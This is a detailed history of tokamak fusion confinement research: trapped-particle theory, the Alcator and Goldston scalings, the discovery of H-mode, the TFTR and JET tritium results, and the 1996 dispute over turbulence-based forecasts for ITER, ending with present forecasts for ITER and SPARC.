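Theorists had already predicted that hot tokamaks would leak. In a ring-shaped machine, a particle that moves mostly across the field lines cannot get through the stronger field on the inner side. It turns back, as in a mirror machine, and bounces back and forth on the outer side, where the field lines curve the wrong way. The average magnetic well therefore does not protect these trapped particles. Kadomtsev and his colleague Oleg Pogutse discovered in 1966 that trapped particles could drive instabilities.

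Early tokamaks were too cool to test the idea, because collisions knocked particles out of their traps before the particles could cross them. In a hotter plasma, collisions are rarer and particles cross their traps faster, so the number of collisions per crossing is proportional to n/T², where n is the density and T the temperature. At the same density, ions at 5 keV collide a hundred times less often per crossing than ions at T-3's 0.5 keV.

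A rough estimate shows why the theorists worried. A ripple in the plasma makes particles drift at a speed of about kT/(eBL), where L is the distance over which the density falls off. If a collision interrupts the drift ν times a second, the diffusion coefficient is about the square of the speed divided by ν. Since ν is proportional to n/T^(3/2),

D ∝ T^(7/2)/(n B² L²)

Raising the temperature from 1 to 10 keV would increase the leak about 3,000 times. A reactor could not work with such losses, and experiments in small, cool machines would not have revealed them.

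In 1975 Edwin Kintner, who led the American fusion programme, told Princeton to add neutral beams to the Princeton Large Torus (PLT) and see what happened. The aim, according to *PLT Neutral Beam Heating Results* (1978), was to produce hot plasmas in which collisions had little effect. The first two beams were running by the autumn of 1977, but impurities from the metal limiter, the part that marks the plasma's edge, radiated away much of the heat. The group fitted a graphite limiter and two more beams, and on 24 July 1978 the ion temperature passed 5 keV. That autumn it reached 6.5 keV with about 2.4 megawatts of beam power. *Neutral beam heating results from the Princeton Large Torus* (1979) reported fewer than 0.1 collisions per crossing over much of the plasma.

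The predicted losses did not appear. Physics Today reported in November 1978 that the group had seen fluctuations once the ions passed 4 keV, and that these might come from trapped particles. It also reported that the losses were smaller than most versions of the theory predicted, so the instability may have existed in a much weaker form than the theorists feared. Robert Goldston presented the PLT results at that year's IAEA conference, where Kadomtsev congratulated him and called the results a very important achievement for future reactors.

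The result also had a political effect. Officials at the US Department of Energy were considering cuts to the fusion budget and tried to play the news down, but it reached the press in August. Over the next year Princeton got more money and changed TFTR's design to aim for breakeven.

### The Alcator scaling

The other encouraging result came from Alcator, a small tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a very strong magnetic field. The field let it carry a large current for its size and hold an unusually dense plasma. Its confinement time rose in proportion to density, and comparison with other machines suggested that it also rose with the square of the plasma's radius:

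τ ∝ n a²

In Alcator the heat leak fell as the density rose, which was surprising because classical theory predicted the opposite.

The formula was very favourable for a reactor. Alcator reached a density of 10²¹ ions per cubic metre and an nτ of 3×10¹⁹ seconds per cubic metre, so its confinement time was about 0.03 seconds. Its plasma was 10 centimetres in radius, which makes the constant in the formula about 3×10⁻²¹. A plasma 3 metres in radius, at 1.1×10²⁰ ions per cubic metre, should then hold its heat for about three seconds, which is enough for ignition at 10 keV. This radius is close to the size assumed for a reactor in the Europhysics News report. Because τ is proportional to density, nτ rises as the square of density, so a designer could increase it by adding fuel until the plasma reached its pressure limit.

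PLT had reached 6.5 keV, but at a central density of only 5×10¹⁹ per cubic metre, and Alcator's dense plasma was at 0.7 keV, so neither machine had come close to a reactor's conditions in both respects. Physics Today concluded that the two results together suggested that a more powerful machine such as TFTR could have good confinement and high temperature at once. In May 1979 it wrote that the PLT result, combined with those of many other tokamaks, extrapolated favourably to a reactor. Both statements assumed that heating a plasma would not change how well it held its heat. The PLT data supported this assumption at low density and modest power, and there were hardly any other data.

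According to *The history of research into improved confinement regimes* (Wagner, 2017), the planners of JET, the European machine, also based its objectives on the Alcator scaling and expected a gain a little below 1.

### Confinement falls as heating rises

The formula first failed at high density. As physicists learned to keep their vessels cleaner, tokamaks could run with denser plasmas, but above a certain density the confinement time stopped rising. Close to the highest density a tokamak could hold, it fell. In the early 1980s, the confinement time in Alcator C, the larger successor to Alcator A, continued to rise with density only after operators began firing pellets of frozen hydrogen into the centre of the plasma.

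The more serious failure came with auxiliary heating. From about 1980, groups at several tokamaks, including TFR near Paris and ISX-B at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, used beams to heat the plasma with more power than its own current supplied. The plasma got hotter, but its confinement time fell as the power increased. EUROfusion's *This discovery made ITER possible* compares this with heating a room vigorously while opening the windows.

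Wagner reports that confinement worsened in the same way whichever direction the heating beams pointed, and also when radio waves heated the electrons or the ions instead. This is evidence against a fault in the beams. In 1986 the Japanese Heliotron-E, a relative of the stellarator, also lost confinement as its heating power rose. Wagner attributes most of the loss in tokamaks to turbulence driven by the ions' temperature gradient. By his account, results from PLT had seemed to show that this instability was less harmful than physicists had feared.

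PLT's results had been misleading because its hottest plasmas were unusual. Their density was low, and the beams heated the ions far more than the electrons. Wagner classes them as the first examples of a "hot-ion mode", which later machines reproduced and which holds heat better than an ordinary beam-heated plasma.

Earlier experiments could not have separated the effect of heating power on confinement from the effects of other quantities. In a tokamak with no auxiliary heating, the current supplies all the power, so an operator who wants more heat must change the current, which also changes the confinement. A formula fitted to such data can leave out the heating power and still fit well. The dependence of confinement on power became visible only when beams let experimenters vary the power while holding the current constant. Opponents of early construction had made nearly the same point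 about temperature in 1977.

### Goldston's scaling

In 1984 Goldston, whom Kadomtsev had congratulated six years earlier, showed a conference in Aachen what happened when he combined the results of many tokamaks. For a plasma with a circular cross-section, his formula is

τ ≈ 0.037 × I R^1.75/(a^0.37 √P)

with the current I in millions of amperes, the power P in megawatts and the two radii in metres. Its main feature is that τ is proportional to I/√P. Density does not appear at all. The confinement time depends strongly on the radius of the ring and hardly at all on the radius of the plasma, whereas simple diffusion makes the plasma's radius the important one.

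Physicists call such a formula a confinement scaling. To make one, they assume that τ is a product of powers of quantities such as the machine's current, field, density and size. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so they can find the exponents with an ordinary statistical fit. *Global energy confinement scaling for neutral-beam-heated tokamaks* applied this method to 677 plasmas from seven machines, including PLT, ISX-B and TFR. The resulting formula describes the data but does not explain them, and it can be wrong outside their range.

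The formula implies that extra heating does nothing for the triple product. TFTR, with a current of 3 million amperes and a density of 5×10¹⁹ ions per cubic metre, gives these averages over the whole plasma:

| Heating power | Confinement time | Stored energy | Temperature | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 0.26 s | 1.3 MJ | 1.5 keV | 1.9×10¹⁹ |
| 20 MW | 0.13 s | 2.6 MJ | 2.9 keV | 1.9×10¹⁹ |

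Quadrupling the heating power halves the confinement time τ. Stored energy is power multiplied by confinement time, so it only doubles, and at constant density n the temperature T doubles too. The product nTτ is therefore unchanged.

The same is true of any machine. The triple product is proportional to the stored energy multiplied by τ, which is Pτ². If τ is proportional to I/√P, then Pτ² is proportional to I², and the power cancels out. Heating still helps a plasma that is too cool, because the triple product that ignition requires is lowest at about 14 keV. But more power could not raise the triple product from 1.9×10¹⁹ to the 4.6×10²⁰ that breakeven needs.

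Only a larger current or a larger machine could raise the triple product. Doubling the current would quadruple it, but the kink instability limits the current for a given field and shape. JET's designers had given its plasma a tall, D-shaped cross-section, which can carry more current than a circular one at the same field. Size also helped. *Initial confinement studies of ohmically heated plasmas* (1984) reported that TFTR, before its beams were in use, held its heat for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Comparison with two smaller Princeton tokamaks suggested that confinement rose as the cube of the machine's dimensions.

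Physicists named the low-confinement state "L-mode", and some called Goldston's result the "Goldston Catastrophe". At the 1986 IAEA conference, a delegate quoted Paul-Henri Rebut, who had led the design of JET, on the "lack of significance of auxiliary heating". In 1988, Rebut and a colleague argued that a reactor with such confinement would be so large and difficult that it might hardly be worth building.

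### The discovery of H-mode

By the time Goldston spoke in Aachen, researchers at the ASDEX tokamak in Garching, near Munich, had found a way round part of the problem. ASDEX was one of the few tokamaks then with a divertor, a separate chamber connected to the edge of the plasma. Extra coils cancelled the short-way field at one or more "X-points" near that edge. Field lines inside the surface that passed through these points stayed in the main chamber, while those outside it led into the divertor. Particles that leaked out therefore struck plates in the divertor, and the hot plasma did not have to touch a limiter.

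The group had just raised ASDEX's beam power from 1.2 to 3 megawatts. On 4 February 1982, in a series of otherwise uniform beam-heated plasmas, one began with the usual poor confinement and then changed abruptly without anyone touching the controls. The glow of hydrogen at the edge dropped at once, the density rose, and the stored energy rose about twice as much as it normally did with the same heating. People in the control room at first suspected impurities or unusually large sawteeth, which are regular collapses of the temperature at the plasma's centre.

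Friedrich Wagner, who led the work, presented it abroad that spring and summer. Some American colleagues told others that the Garching group was making a measurement error. They questioned him for an hour at a special evening session of the IAEA conference in Baltimore that September, and then accepted the result. Physicists now call the new state "H-mode", for high confinement.

According to Wagner's *A quarter-century of H-mode studies* (2007), the first experiments showed that H-mode appeared only above a minimum heating power, which was lower for deuterium than for ordinary hydrogen. At the same settings, a plasma could be in either L-mode or H-mode but never in between, and its confinement time was about twice as long in H-mode. The density fell in L-mode even though the control system was adding a great deal of gas, and rose in H-mode with the gas supply shut off. The change between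 the two states could take as little as a ten-thousandth of a second, hundreds of times less than the confinement time, so the improvement did not come from the plasma gradually warming.

Sawtooth collapses, which send pulses of heat outwards, showed where the change took place. X-ray detectors at the edge could follow each pulse. In L-mode the pulse crossed the plasma boundary and escaped. When a large pulse triggered H-mode, the heat stopped just inside the boundary and built up there. A thin insulating layer had formed at the edge, with a temperature difference of several million degrees across it. In later measurements on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, density fluctuations in this layer fell by at least half within a ten-thousandth of a second. Physicists had not expected this, because the pressure gradient that drives the turbulence becomes much steeper there at the same time.

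A layer this thin can double the energy in the whole plasma because turbulence further in tends to hold the temperature profile to a nearly fixed shape, so a hotter edge makes the centre hotter in proportion. The steep edge also breaks down in regular bursts, a new problem that came with the good confinement.

No theory had predicted H-mode, and some physicists first thought it was a return to the confinement that tokamaks had without auxiliary heating. Experiments on DIII-D disproved this in 1989, producing H-mode plasmas that held heat more than twice as long as the best high-density plasmas heated by the current alone. By then, physicists had reproduced H-mode on PDX at Princeton, Doublet III in San Diego and JET. JET's designers had planned for a limiter, but H-mode was possible there because the shaping coils were strong enough to make an X-point inside the vessel.

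### Why a factor of two mattered so much

Confinement still worsened with heating in H-mode. *H-Mode Energy Confinement Scaling from the DIII-D and JET Tokamaks* (1990) fitted the two machines' results with a confinement time τ that rose almost exactly in proportion to the current and fell as the 0.46 power of the heating power, so quadrupling the heating power cut τ nearly in half. At every level of power, H-mode doubled the L-mode confinement time, which quadrupled the triple product because the triple product is proportional to Pτ². To get the same improvement in L-mode, a designer would have had to double the current.

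That was enough to keep the large machines useful, but not to let anyone promise ignition. In 1986 American physicists proposed the Compact Ignition Tokamak, a small machine with a very strong field, to produce 400 megawatts for five seconds at a cost of $0.7 billion. The Department of Energy withdrew it in 1989 because nobody could guarantee that it would ignite. Meade, an advocate of such machines, later calculated that it would have reached a gain of 35, even with confinement 8 per cent below what the standard H-mode formula predicts. His calculation used a formula fitted to data gathered after the cancellation, so officials in 1989 could not have known this. The formulas available to them gave very different answers, much as those available to forecasters had in 1966.

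### Goals and results

TFTR had a circular plasma and no divertor, and it got its best results with a different method. In 1986 its operators found that if they cleaned the walls thoroughly, kept the edge density low and fired equal beams in both directions around the ring, the density and temperature became sharply peaked at the centre. These "supershots" eventually held heat up to 3.7 times as long as L-mode plasmas, with ions as hot as 38 keV. But TFTR could not combine its highest temperatures with its highest nτ. By the mid-1980s it had reached 20 keV with an nτ of 1.5×10¹⁹ and, using frozen pellets, an nτ ten times higher at only 1.5 keV. The project's manager expected breakeven conditions in 1987 and tritium experiments from 1989.

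In November 1991, JET ran two cautious pulses with only about a tenth tritium in the fuel, and Callen and colleagues put their peak fusion power at almost 2 megawatts. TFTR began its tritium experiments in December 1993 and produced 10.7 megawatts in 1994 with equal parts of deuterium and tritium. JET used the same mixture in 1997 and reached 16 megawatts.

| Machine | Goal | Best result |
|---|---|---|
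| TFTR | Breakeven, after the changes of 1978–79 | 10.7 MW in 1994, Q of about 0.27 |
| JET | Q a little below 1, on the Alcator scaling | 16 MW in 1997, Q of about 0.64 |
| JT-60 | Breakeven conditions, without tritium | Calculated Q of 1.25 in 1998 |

TFTR fell short of breakeven by a factor of nearly four, although fusion power in the core of the plasma reached about 0.8 of the heating power deposited there. Many of its fusions came from beam ions, as its designers had intended. Over about a thousand pulses with tritium, physicists also made their first good measurements of helium nuclei heating a plasma.

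JET came close to what its planners had expected, even though the Alcator scaling they relied on had failed. H-mode, which was unknown when they designed the machine, made up the loss. Without it, by the Pτ² rule, the same heating would have given about a quarter of the triple product. The record 16 megawatts was a peak that lasted less than a second. JET's largest energy output from a single pulse that year, 22 megajoules, came from a longer, steadier plasma at about 4 megawatts.

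JT-60's figure calls for more caution than the other two because the machine never contained tritium. Its physicists measured how fast deuterium fused with deuterium and calculated what a plasma of half deuterium and half tritium would have produced under the same conditions. They had rebuilt the machine around 1990 with a larger plasma and a different divertor. In 1996 it reached an ion temperature of 45 keV, then a record.

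### JET's last campaigns and after

After 1997, JET did not run another full deuterium-tritium campaign for more than twenty years. Meanwhile, its engineers replaced the vessel's carbon lining, which absorbed tritium, with the beryllium and tungsten then planned for ITER. In December 2021 JET released 59 megajoules of fusion energy in five seconds, an average of about 11 megawatts, at a gain of about a third. In October 2023, in its final tritium campaign, it released 69 megajoules from about 0.2 milligrams of fuel. JET shut down that December, after 40 years.

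The last campaigns tripled the fusion energy from one pulse but did not raise the gain. They aimed for the kind of steady plasma ITER will need, which has somewhat lower peak performance.

Research on other machines has since focused mainly on duration. EAST, a Chinese tokamak with superconducting coils, held an H-mode plasma for 1,066 seconds in January 2025, and the French tokamak WEST ran a plasma for 1,337 seconds the following month. Neither used tritium, and both were far below JET's triple product. JT-60SA, a Japanese and European machine with a plasma larger than JET's, produced its first plasma in October 2023 and will not use tritium either.

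## Turbulence theory and the disputed forecast for ITER, 1994 to today

The confinement formulas of the 1980s described how much heat a tokamak loses but not why. In the mid-1990s a few theorists concluded that they could calculate most of the loss from the equations that govern the plasma. They applied the method to the ITER design of the time, which had nearly three times JET's radius, and predicted that the machine would fall far short of its goals.

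### How small eddies carry heat out

In a curved magnetic field, ions drift slowly up or down, and hot ions drift faster than cool ones. A small disturbance on the outer side of the ring can leave patches of slightly hotter and cooler plasma stacked one above another. The difference in drift speed then makes positive charge collect on one boundary of each hot patch and negative charge on the other. The resulting electric field, acting with the magnetic field, pushes the hot patches outwards and the cool ones inwards. The outward flow brings plasma from nearer the hot centre, which makes the hot patches hotter still, so the disturbance grows.

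On the inner side of the ring, the same push moves hot patches towards the centre of the plasma and draws cooler plasma in behind them, so the disturbance fades. The twisted field lines connect the two sides, so the instability grows only if the growth on the outer side outweighs the damping on the inner side. Physicists call it the ion-temperature-gradient instability, because its energy comes from the temperature difference between core and edge. Its eddies are roughly ten ion gyroradii wide (the gyroradius is the radius of the circle an ion follows), which is a few centimetres in a reactor.

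The argument that gave Bohm diffusion also gives the size of this leak, with one change. An eddy of width λ can only mix plasma from across its own width, so it disturbs the temperature by a fraction of about λ/L, where L is the distance over which the temperature falls. The voltage fluctuates by the same fraction of kT/e, and the diffusion coefficient becomes

D ≈ (kT/eB) × (λ/L)

Because λ is a fixed multiple of the gyroradius, the leak shrinks relative to the Bohm rate as the machine gets larger. Physicists call this gyro-Bohm diffusion.

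### Why the core depends on the edge

The instability needs a steep enough temperature gradient, which theorists measure by R/L_T, the ring's radius multiplied by the temperature gradient and divided by the temperature. Below a critical value, often around 4 to 6, the eddies die out. Above it, the heat leak rises so fast that extra heating produces stronger turbulence and only a slightly steeper gradient, a property called stiffness. Hammett (2004), in *Turbulence & Transport in Magnetic Fusion Plasmas*, compares this with the outer layers of the sun, where rising gas carries the heat and keeps the gradient very close to its own critical value.

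If the gradient cannot move far from the threshold, the temperature follows

T(r) ≈ T_edge × exp[(a − r)/L_T]

and the core temperature is a fixed multiple of the edge temperature. In an H-mode plasma, the edge value that matters is the temperature at the top of the thin insulating layer, which physicists call the pedestal. In ITER's 1996 design, with a ring radius of 8.14 metres and a plasma radius of 2.8 metres, an R/L_T of 5 all the way in would make the centre about 5.6 times as hot as the pedestal. A pedestal at 3 keV would give nearly 17 keV in the centre, and one at 1.5 keV would give about 8 keV. Fusion power rises roughly as the square of the temperature in this range, so halving the pedestal temperature would cut the power to about a quarter.

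JET provided some evidence of this. When a burst of instability or a deliberate puff of cold material chilled the plasma's edge, the centre responded within a few milliseconds, hundreds of times faster than heat normally crosses the plasma. In *First Principles Calculations of Tokamak Energy Transport*, Kotschenreuther, Dorland and colleagues reproduced the effect by lowering the edge temperature in their model. The temperature gradient just inside the edge then exceeded the threshold for turbulence, which grew and flattened the gradient, and the disturbance moved inwards layer by layer.

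### Fitting past machines

ITER's designers used a confinement scaling fitted to H-mode plasmas from six tokamaks instead of calculating the turbulence. In this scaling, the confinement time rose as the 1.06 power of the current and the 1.8 power of the ring's radius, and fell as the 0.68 power of the heating power. The statistical errors on these exponents were small, and the fit looked good.

Any forecast for ITER had to go beyond the data in the normalised gyroradius, ρ*, which is the ion gyroradius divided by the plasma's radius. Two plasmas of different sizes should behave alike if they have the same ρ*, shape, safety factor, ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, and number of collisions per crossing. Existing tokamaks can match ITER in the others, but their ρ* is too large. At 10 keV, the 1996 ITER design would have had a gyroradius of about 2.5 millimetres and a ρ* of about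 1/1,100, compared with about 1/290 for a JET plasma at 5 keV in a 3-tesla field.

The effect of ρ* on confinement is therefore crucial. With the other numbers held fixed, the product of field and confinement time rises as 1/ρ*² if the plasma leaks at a Bohm-like rate and as 1/ρ*³ if it leaks at the gyro-Bohm rate. Formulas that give identical results for JET could therefore differ by a factor of nearly four for ITER.

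According to Hammett, physicists tested the formula by fitting it to five tokamaks and using it to predict confinement in JET, the largest in the database. The formula fitted the five to within about 12 per cent, but JET's measured confinement times were on average about a third shorter than it predicted. Simple statistics had implied an average error of about 6 per cent. The machines evidently differed in ways that the formula did not include, so the designers' error estimate for ITER was too small. Hammett had helped to build the rival turbulence model, but he wrote that the main criticism of ITER rested on this weakness in the experimental scalings and had nothing to do with complex turbulence theories.

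### Calculating the leak

William Dorland and Michael Kotschenreuther at the University of Texas developed the turbulence model with Hammett and Michael Beer at Princeton. According to Hammett, theoretical estimates from the late 1980s disagreed with experiments by factors of 10 to 100, and they usually predicted that the leak would be strongest in the hot core, although experiments found it strongest near the edge.

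The full equations for a plasma follow every particle's position and velocity, including its circling millions of times a second. Averaging over the circles gives the gyrokinetic equations, which keep the slower motions that matter for turbulence. A further simplification, called gyrofluid, replaces the spread of particle velocities with a few quantities such as density, flow and temperature, and adds terms to approximate the effects it leaves out. Computers of the early 1990s could solve the gyrofluid equations for a thin tube of plasma. In *Quantitative predictions of tokamak energy confinement from first-principles simulations with kinetic effects*, Kotschenreuther, Dorland and colleagues (1995) typically simulated about 1.5 per cent of TFTR's volume for half a millisecond.

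The heat leak depends on at least nine quantities, and simulating all their combinations would have taken far too many runs. The group instead used a faster calculation, which gives the growth rate of each small disturbance, to make a rough estimate of the leak. The ratio of the true leak to this estimate varied only slowly, so a modest number of full simulations could fix the ratio while hundreds of the faster calculations mapped the rest. They estimated that if this halved the number of points needed for each of the nine quantities, it would reduce the number of full simulations by a factor of 512. From this they derived a formula for the heat leak that contained nothing fitted to experiments.

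They tested it on more than 70 L-mode plasmas from TFTR and about two dozen supershots. For the L-mode plasmas it predicted the confinement time to within about 10 per cent, and in one series at rising power it did better than the standard empirical formula for L-mode:

| Heating power | Measured confinement time | Turbulence model | Empirical formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 MW | 172 ms | 159 ms | 140 ms |
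| 9.0 MW | 147 ms | 145 ms | 99 ms |
| 18.7 MW | 94 ms | 91 ms | 72 ms |

The model predicted too little leakage in the outer part of the plasma, so the group took the temperature at 80 per cent of the radius from measurements and calculated only the temperatures further in. This favoured the model in the comparison, because in a stiff plasma the temperature at that radius determines much of the temperature closer to the centre.

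For some TFTR plasmas, the model's temperatures disagreed with the measured ones, and the theorists asked the experimenters to analyse their data again. In Hammett's account, a colleague recalls that the theorists were right and the original analysis was wrong. This was another success for the model, and one that a fit to old data could not have had. By July 1996, *Breakthroughs in Understanding Tokamak Plasma Turbulence*, by Dorland, Kotschenreuther and colleagues, described the work as a major step forward but listed the edge and several kinds of plasma as unsolved.

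### The forecast that ITER would fall short

ITER, as designed in 1996, was meant to ignite and produce 1,500 megawatts for about 1,000 seconds. Its designers expected a confinement time of 6 seconds, give or take 30 per cent. From March 1995, Dorland and Kotschenreuther told ITER's scientists and officials that turbulence might make the confinement time much shorter.

They published their case at the IAEA conference in Montreal in October 1996. Since the core depends on the pedestal, they looked at how the pedestal changes with size. Published measurements from seven tokamaks, with ring radii from 0.6 to 3.1 metres, showed that the insulating layer was always a similar number of gyroradii wide. JET's layer was about 2.5 centimetres wide. ITER's ions would have gyroradii about as small as JET's, so its layer would be no wider, although its plasma would be nearly three times as large. Large-scale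 instabilities limit how steeply the pressure can fall across the layer, so a thin layer means a low pedestal.

If the pedestal reached only 300 eV and the centre needed 15 keV, the temperature would have to rise fiftyfold. That requires an average R/L_T of about 12, which is typical of the poor confinement in L-mode. Kotschenreuther and colleagues made a more generous assumption about the edge in their full calculation and still found a confinement time of only about 3.4 seconds. They estimated that an ITER with L-mode confinement would have a Q of about 1.

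They admitted that they could not calculate the height of the pedestal, because the physics of the edge was too complex. They argued from scaling rules and measured widths that it would be low. They compared ITER with a pipe, in which friction depends on a thin layer of fluid at the wall. As the layer thins, the roughness of the wall begins to determine the friction, and tests made on a thicker layer no longer predict it. ITER's edge would also lie well outside the tested range. In a combined measure of pressure and ρ* that they used for the edge, no H-mode plasma in the database exceeded 45, and ITER would need 160.

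At the same conference, Connor, Alexander and colleagues (1996) reported in *Validation of 1-D Transport and Sawtooth Models for ITER* that twelve modellers had tested eleven rival models against plasmas from many tokamaks. Few models had errors below about 30 per cent, which was no better than the empirical scalings, and none stood out as the best.

### *Science* and the designers' answer

ITER was already in political trouble. In January 1996 a panel of advisers to the American president had proposed cutting the project's estimated $10 billion cost by about half. That June, *Physics Today* printed a debate titled *Build the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor?* (Sessler, Stix and Rosenbluth, 1996). Andrew Sessler and Stix, the Princeton physicist who had worked on stellarators, argued for abandoning the machine. Marshall Rosenbluth, by then ITER's chief scientist, defended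 it.

On 6 December 1996 *Science* published James Glanz's article "Turbulence May Sink Titanic Reactor". Fusion Program Notes' *Media Event* (1996), a bulletin from an organisation that promoted fusion research, summarises it. Glanz reported that ITER might return no more than a few times the energy used to heat it, a less pessimistic forecast than the Q of 1 in the conference paper. He quoted Rosenbluth, who called the theory "a remarkable intellectual achievement", and Anne Davies, the head of the American fusion programme, who was still fairly confident that ITER would ignite. CNN's coverage was blunter. It showed Dorland saying that the fuel would be too cold, and told viewers that taxpayers were spending $55 million a year on the project.

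Geoffrey Cordey of JET, who chaired ITER's expert group on confinement, called the model's agreement with experiments "statistically questionable". David Baldwin of General Atomics said that it did not describe the heat lost by electrons and failed at the edge of the plasma. The model did fail at the edge, as the theorists themselves had said. This made their forecast less certain, but ITER's designers could not calculate how the plasma behaved at the edge either.

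ITER's Technical Advisory Committee was meeting in Tokyo when the article appeared. In its statement of 7 December, reprinted in Fusion Program Notes' *Response to Science Article* (1996), the committee judged that the designers had chosen the machine's parameters well. It considered fits to experimental data the best-tested way to predict ITER's performance and thought turbulence models needed more checking before anyone relied on their predictions.

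Ten days later, Fusion Power Associates' *FPA Letter to Science* (1996) complained about a *Science* press release announcing that the reactor "won't work". The letter cited the confinement group's minutes, according to which the Texas model had "performed no better" than the others, and added that the other models predicted adequate performance. This was weaker support for ITER than the letter implied, because if models fit existing plasmas about equally well but disagree about ITER, the fits cannot show which forecast is right.

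Two years later the disagreement was just as wide. Mikkelsen, Bateman and colleagues, in *Tests of 1-D Transport Models, and Their Predictions for ITER*, compared twelve models with measurements from six tokamaks. Models based on theory did about as well as models based on data, and the highest forecast of ITER's fusion power was six times the lowest. Most of the models forecast 1,000 megawatts, a Q of 10, if the pedestal temperature reached at least 4 keV. The stiff models' forecasts fell sharply at lower temperatures.

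### The American review of 1997

Before the article appeared, the US Department of Energy had asked for an outside review of the design. Goldston sat on the main panel, and Dorland, Kotschenreuther and Hammett were in its plasma physics group. Conn, Baldwin and colleagues (1997), in *Review of the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) Detailed Design Report*, called the engineering design a sound basis for negotiating construction, but thought 6 seconds was optimistic for the planned type of plasma.

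The panel widened the margin of error from 30 to 50 per cent, which gave a confinement time between 3 and 9 seconds and a Q between about 4 and infinity. The Texas forecast of 3.4 seconds was near the bottom of that range. The panel concluded that ignition could not be assured but remained a reasonable possibility, and that ITER would be able to study a plasma heated largely by its own fusion even if it performed poorly. It asked the designers to allow for up to about 200 megawatts of outside heating in case of poor performance.

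The panel's doubts came mainly from how ITER would operate. It was to run at 1.5 times the Greenwald density, an empirical limit equal to the current in millions of amperes divided by πa², in units of 10²⁰ per cubic metre, and confinement usually gets worse near this limit. ITER would also have little more heating power than H-mode requires, and its plasma would rotate slowly, whereas beams in many smaller tokamaks spin the plasma in a way that weakens turbulence. Most plasmas in the database were far from all three conditions. The panel left the turbulence models out of its numerical range because physicists did not agree on them, and asked for experiments to test how stiff real plasmas are.

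### The Cyclone comparison

A group of theorists then checked the simulations against one another in a project called Cyclone. *Comparisons and Physics Basis of Tokamak Transport Models and Turbulence Simulations*, by Dimits, Bateman and colleagues, reported the results in 2000. The group took the conditions halfway out in an H-mode plasma from DIII-D, simplified them so that every code could solve the same problem, and calculated the heat leak at various temperature gradients. At the real plasma's gradient, the gyrofluid simulations gave a heat leak 3.3 times as large as the more exact gyrokinetic ones did, and the Texas formula gave one 2.7 times as large.

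Much of the error came from the treatment of zonal flows, thin layers of plasma created by the turbulence. These layers slide past one another the short way around the ring and tear the eddies apart. Rosenbluth and Fred Hinton had shown that part of such a flow survives indefinitely in a plasma without collisions, and their formula gives about 11 per cent for the Cyclone conditions. The gyrofluid equations let the flow die away completely, so the simulated eddies grew too strong. When the flows persisted, turbulence did not carry heat until R/L_T reached about 6, although the instability began at 4.

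A threefold error in the heat leak affects the forecast less than its size suggests, because forecasters know a tokamak's heating power and have to predict its temperature. In a stiff plasma, a large change in the leak corresponds to a small change in the temperature gradient. At the same heating power, the Texas formula predicted a gradient only 20 to 33 per cent too low.

An error of that size still matters near ignition, where more fusion produces more heating. Dimits and colleagues estimated Q for the 1996 ITER design with 100 megawatts of outside heating and a pedestal at 3 keV. The original formula gave 5.6, and a version adjusted to match the gyrokinetic results gave 13.5. The design needed 15 to produce its 1,500 megawatts. Lower pedestal temperatures gave lower values, and the researchers considered a pedestal below 1.5 keV quite possible. They also noted that Q could be lower than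 the adjusted formula predicted, because collisions weaken zonal flows and the simplified problem left out turbulence driven by electrons.

The Texas group had therefore overestimated the turbulence, but Hammett later wrote that correcting the mistake was not enough on its own to ensure the first ITER's success.

### What changed in the smaller ITER

Congress ended American participation in 1998, and the remaining partners asked for a machine at about half the cost. Hammett's comparison of the two designs includes most of these figures:

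| | 1996 design | 2001 design |
|---|---|---|
| Ring radius | 8.14 m | 6.2 m |
| Plasma radius | 2.8 m | 2.0 m |
| Plasma current | 21 MA | 15.1 MA |
| Fusion power | 1,500 MW | 400 MW |
| Density divided by the Greenwald limit | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| ρ* at 10 keV | about 1/1,100 | about 1/730 |

The turbulence forecast did not cause ITER's reduction in size. The presidential panel had called for a cheaper machine eleven months before the *Science* article, and a designer who expected poor confinement would have made ITER larger. Matsumoto (2001) described the new design's physics assumptions as basically the same as those of 1998. However, the goal changed from ignition to a Q of 10.

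The critics had more influence on other features, though it is hard to separate their part from the engineers'. The new design divides the central magnet into segments, which lets operators shape the plasma's cross-section more strongly. The 1997 panel had recommended this, and Hammett recalls that some American physicists had pressed for it before their country withdrew. Stronger shaping raises the density limit, so ITER no longer has to run above it. When his group first raised the issue in 1995, some of ITER's designers replied that the machine needed the high density to protect its divertor. The smaller machine puts about a third as much power through each metre of the divertor.

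### Forecasts for ITER and SPARC now

ITER's present target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain (Q) of 10. The standard confinement scaling, which the expert group recommended in 1999, predicts a confinement time of about 3.7 seconds, enough to reach that target. In 2021 an international group refitted the database after adding plasmas from JET and the German tokamak ASDEX Upgrade with their new metal walls. Confinement time rises almost as the square of the ring's radius in the older formula, but only slightly faster than the radius itself in the new one. The new formula predicts a somewhat shorter confinement time for ITER. By the formula for gain near ignition, a confinement time 20 per cent shorter, with nothing else changed, would reduce ITER's Q from 10 to a little under 6.

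Computers are now fast enough to calculate ITER's temperature and density directly with gyrokinetic simulations, as a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did in 2024. At each of several depths, the simulations calculated the heat leak for a trial temperature profile. A statistical model trained on the earlier runs then chose the next profile to try, and this continued until the leak matched the heating. The calculation gave close to 500 megawatts at a Q of 10. The core was stiff, and reducing the outside heating raised Q above 17. The calculation assumed a pedestal instead of solving for the edge. In the early 2000s, two simpler turbulence models had estimated that ITER needs a pedestal temperature between 2.3 and 3.9 keV to reach a Q of 10.

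Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a much smaller tokamak than ITER, in Massachusetts. Its ring has a radius of 1.85 metres, and new superconductors give it a magnetic field of 12.2 tesla. In 2020 its designers forecast a Q of about 11 from the standard scaling and about 9 from a turbulence model combined with a separate model of the pedestal. The official goal is only a Q above 2, which leaves room for a large error in the forecasts. Gyrokinetic simulations in 2024 predicted that SPARC could pass breakeven even in L-mode, and that its performance would depend strongly on the pressure near the edge.

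### Which method has the better record

No forecast by either method for a tokamak larger than JET has been confirmed, because no such machine has yet run at full power. JET's last tritium experiments were a partial test. In 2019 modellers using several codes expected 11 to 15 megawatts of fusion power, and the best pulse two years later averaged 10 to 11. But that pulse used about 85 per cent tritium to get more fusions from the heating beams, and an equal mix of deuterium and tritium produced less. The experiments also tested a change of fuel, not of size, in a machine that physicists had studied for decades.

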